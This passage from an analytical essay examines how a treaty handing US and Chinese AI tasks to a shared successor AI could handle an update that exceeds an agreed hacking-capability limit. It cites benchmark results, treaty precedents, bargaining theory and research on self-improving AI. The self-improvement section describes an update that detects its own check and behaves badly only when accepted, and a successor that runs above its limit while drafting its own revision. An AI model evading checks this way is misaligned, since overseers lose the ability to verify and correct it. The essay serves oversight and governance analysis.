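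The test made the attack easier than a real one. The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that the institute had also disabled the safeguards that restrict hacking in public use. Testing without safeguards is the right choice for a treaty limit on capability, because a government that obtained the weights could also remove the safeguards. The comparison between models still holds, since Sol failed where the Astra models succeeded.

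Progress looks smoother on a test with more levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest group. Inspectors using these scores would have seen a large rise, and the test could still have measured further gains. But Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what a model can do next.

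Models have improved a lot on all of these tests since the spring. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an easier AISI test network, which represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If a treaty had left room for six months of growth on this index, that single release would probably have used up all of it.

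The jump was in exploiting known flaws, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new ones. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but some of that rise may have come from a surge in spending brought by Anthropic's programme for securing software. In curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A limit on "hacking ability" would therefore need separate figures for skills such as finding flaws and exploiting them.

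Two versions of Mythos Preview also differed greatly in capability. An early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April was much stronger. Approving a model by name would cover both, so the treaty should tie each approval to one exact set of weights.

Estimates of the trend also go out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Growth over 36 months would be 23-fold at the first rate and about 200-fold at the second. Negotiators who had based a ceiling on the November estimate would have had to reopen it three months later.

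### Four responses to a successor that is too strong

The parties could reload the last approved version, return tasks to the national systems, amend the design to allow the new capability level, or let the successor propose its own revision, but each option gives somebody a reason to delay.

| Response | Who gains from delay | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Reload the last approved version | The party with the stronger national system, or one that is cheating | Nobody, if the treaty makes it automatic |
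| Return tasks to national systems | The party that depends least on the successor | Neither party, for its own tasks; either one, for shared tasks |
| Amend the design | The party that can demand more for its consent | Either party |
| Let the successor propose a revision | The successor, if it runs above the limit meanwhile | Either party, if it understands the proposal |

Engineers can reload an old version quickly because they only need a stored copy of the weights. This restores known behaviour and lets the two sides postpone all their disagreements. But they must agree before they can move forward again, so a side that prefers the status quo can prolong the delay by disputing each repair. The old version may also contain the fault that the new one was meant to fix.

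OpenAI has done something similar on its own. In August 2026, it wrote that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The company delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), then launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a Critical rating. OpenAI treated doubt as enough reason to stop, which is a sensible standard for a treaty. But it decided alone when to go ahead, and in a handover two rivals would have to decide that together.

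Returning tasks to the national systems works only while those systems still run and people still know how to use them. It also favours the country with the better system, which at present would be the United States. Shared tasks, such as inspecting both countries' data centres, cannot be returned to either national system, because neither side would accept the other's AI as inspector.

Raising the ceiling on the successor's abilities may be justified if the new ability turns out to be harmless, or if the old limit was a bad guess. But if the parties raise the ceiling each time the successor passes it, it won't restrain the successor at all. To guard against this, they could ask whether they would have approved the higher level before the successor reached it, and require new safety evidence before voting.

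The successor may well write the best proposal for revising the design, since it knows its own workings and could draft in hours what takes negotiators months. The governments would keep a formal veto, but a veto is little use if neither government can follow the argument for the proposal. The handover in *AI 2027* has this flaw, because the AIs design Consensus-1 and the humans approve it without understanding it.

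### How two treaties handled new knowledge

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fast procedure for changing limits and a slow one for adding chemicals. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. Based on their reports, the parties may *adjust* the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Adding a chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

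The procedure worked well. The original treaty would have halved use of the main chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a complete phase-out, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries, and no legislature had to ratify the new dates.

A handover treaty could divide its terms the same way. The capability ceiling, the number of test runs and the length of a hold would be adjustable, while changing the successor's purpose or its authority over weapons would need an amendment. But the Montreal timetable is far too slow. Proposals must circulate six months before the meeting, so a change takes about a year. If capabilities double every four months, they grow eightfold in that time. Majority voting also wouldn't help in a treaty with two parties, because a two-thirds majority would require both to agree. With more members, the rule that each group must have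 its own majority would still give the American and Chinese camps a veto each.

American and Soviet negotiators faced a problem closer to that of AI when they wrote the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. They knew how to limit interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but lasers might one day do the same job. In a supplementary text, Agreed Statement D, they provided for systems "based on other physical principles". If anyone created such a system, the two sides would discuss specific limits on it and adopt them by amending the treaty.

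This was a sound default for deployment, because neither side could deploy the new technology until both had agreed. But the sides later disagreed over what either could do before then. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted missile defences in space, announced a broad reading under which it could develop and test space-based lasers and needed Soviet consent only to deploy them. The Soviet Union and many American senators defended the older reading, under which the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based defences covered every technology. Congress refused to pay for tests that the older reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration returned to that reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

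The equivalent clause for a successor would cover abilities that nobody had listed. It should state whether engineers may study such an ability, whether the successor may use it in tests and whether it may use it at work. A strict version would permit study in a sealed, jointly monitored laboratory and forbid any use until both governments agree. Any such clause could still be disputed, as the parties to Agreed Statement D argued for years over a text that both had signed.

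### Renegotiation and hold-up

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it does not specify what happens in every future event, either because the parties cannot foresee some events or because no court could verify them. When such an event occurs, the parties renegotiate. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the theory of incomplete contracts in 1986, and Hart and John Moore developed it. The theory explains how expecting to renegotiate changes what the parties do beforehand.

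Suppose Chinese engineers could spend 4 units developing a method that would make the successor worth 6 units more, for a joint gain of 2. Once China has spent the money, the United States can refuse to approve the improvement unless it gets half the benefit. China would then spend 4 to receive 3, so it would not develop the method. This problem is called *hold-up*, and it is another reason merely requiring countries to contribute advances would bring in few of them. A treaty that repaid the cost of any method the successor used would prevent China's loss.

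Hold-up also affects the order in which the parties give up their own systems. Suppose the completed handover is worth 10 to the two countries together, and that if talks collapse, the United States can fall back on a national system worth 4 and China on one worth 2. Agreement is therefore worth an extra 4, and splitting that gain equally leaves the United States with 6 and China with 4. If China keeps its promise to move its chips to the successor first, its fallback drops to 0. Agreement is then worth an extra 6, and an equal split leaves the United States with 7 and China with 3, one less than before. If both fallbacks instead drop by 2, the outcome remains 6 and 4. These payoffs are invented, but they illustrate why a country might refuse to move first even when it trusts the successor.

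When a contract can't cover every case, Grossman and Hart would decide who has *residual control*, the right to make every decision that the contract leaves open. They would give it to the party whose investment matters most. In Hart and Moore's basic model, two people should not both hold a veto over the same asset, because each can then block the other to extract better terms. Rival governments that jointly controlled a successor would each hold such a veto, but they would probably accept the inefficiency, since the alternative is to let one of them control the successor.

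The negotiators could still reduce the loss by agreeing in advance on a default, meaning what happens if the talks fail. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey showed in 1994 that a well-chosen default, combined with a rule on who makes the offers, can restore the incentive to invest. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that people can often write good contracts about events they cannot describe, as long as they can foresee what the events will be worth to each side. Negotiators of a handover could hardly foresee that. These models also assume a court that enforces the default, which two nuclear powers do not have. Their default has to be something they can enforce physically, such as shared control of the chips and a stored copy of the last approved version.

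### Would the successor's aims survive its own improvement?

A system that rewrites itself may end up with different aims. This is a deeper worry than growth in capability alone, which the parties could discuss in numbers. An AI that wanted to keep its aims from changing could not predict in detail what a smarter version of itself would do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this difficulty the *Vingean principle* in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The AI would have to judge the new version in general terms.

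Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that do this by formal proof. The approach runs into Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955:

1. The current AI will build a new version only if it can prove that the new version's actions will be acceptable.
2. The new version acts only when it has proved that an action is acceptable.
3. The current AI cannot foresee each of those proofs, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the new version proves is true.
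4. If both versions reason in the same formal system, Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent system can assure itself that a proof of some statement would be reliable only if it can already prove that statement.

The current AI could certify a new version that used a weaker system of proof, but then each generation would have to reason more weakly than the last. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that blind trust also fails, because agents that blindly trust their future selves can put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real AIs would act entirely on proofs, and today's models do not. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore replaces full certification with approximate trust in a new version over a limited period.

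Recent work has moved the problem from the AI's own reasoning to the tests that others apply. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. For any such check, there is a possible update that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Randomising the check doesn't help, and keeping it secret makes such an update harder to write but not impossible.

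That is a worst case, and useful checks are still possible. If inspectors limit the time for each test and the number of updates they consider, they can reliably tell whether an update raises the test score. But Moser and colleagues show that a rising score can mislead. Imagine a successor that can do ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen steadily to 5 without anyone cheating, but it can now do only five tasks.

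Comparing the fifth version with the original under the same time limit would not reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a much longer time limit. In a handover, that would mean running long trials at the end of each stage as well as quick checks after each repair. Their theorems concern fully automatic checks, so they don't rule out a role for human judgment.

There is little evidence from real systems. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a method for measuring and limiting changes in a model's alignment as it improves itself, and reports better results with stable alignment, but on only three kinds of benchmark task. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites findings that alignment can shift over even a few updates, and treats longer series as an open question. It adds that testers must recheck every earlier guarantee when the process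 that produces the updates changes.

The successor could therefore help draft a revision, but it should not judge it. Engineers should make the change outside the running system, and the governments should treat the result as a new model that must pass the full tests.

### A worked case

Suppose the parties ratify the agreement in month 8 and divide the rest of the handover into five stages: building and training (months 8 to 17), testing (17 to 20), civilian tasks (20 to 26), military and intelligence tasks (26 to 32) and retirement of the national systems (32 to 35). The national systems have been frozen since month 14. The agreed design requires that the successor break into a hardened test network in fewer than 5% of attempts. During the testing stage it failed to break in on all 60 attempts, which gives 95% confidence that it met the limit. Sixty such runs would cost about $10,000 at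 GPT-6.2 Astra's median price.

In month 23, halfway through the third stage, engineers prepare an update to fix errors in the successor's handling of supply chains. The treaty requires a retest before the update goes into service, and the updated version breaks in on 24 of 60 runs. What follows should already be in the treaty:

1. *On the same day*, the update goes under seal and the version approved in month 20 carries on. This needs no vote. No further tasks move to the successor.
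2. *Within a week*, both parties rerun the test on the old version, with the same tools they used on the new one. If it now breaks in as well, the original test missed something and there is no safe version to keep. The civilian tasks then go back to the national systems.
3. *Within a month*, if the old version passes, the engineers produce a repaired update without the new ability. Each party tests it separately for another month.
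4. *By month 26*, the governments either approve the repair or keep the old version. They may raise the 5% limit only if both agree and new safety evidence supports it.

The last step is the most likely to cause trouble. The United States has the better national system, so it can wait, and it may ask for concessions before it approves the repair. China may suspect that the repair is a pretext, or may itself favour delay if it has a hidden programme. To weaken both sides' motives for delay, the treaty could require the parties to take back chips in equal lots during a deadlock, so that neither side's fallback improves relative to the other's.

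Even if they approve the repair on time, the delay is three months, so retirement now runs from month 35 to month 38. Gan's 18.9-month limit on cooperation would expire in about month 33, before this final stage begins. If the parties had done matched, verified safety research since the freeze began, the limit would move to about month 39 and the schedule would just fit. Both limits depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but a treaty with no spare time would be in trouble under most assumptions.

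The same failure in month 36 would be much worse. Some national systems would already be off, and if the old version had failed the retest too, the parties would have to choose between relying on a successor they no longer trusted and leaving tasks with no AI to do them. They should run the longest and hardest tests before they start retiring national systems, and keep at least one working national system on each side until they have the results.

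By the time the repair is retested, the engineers will know the test network and may have removed only the successor's ability to break into that one. A convincing retest needs a network they have never seen. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so to have a new network ready by month 25, the parties would have to start building it in month 20, three months before anything went wrong.
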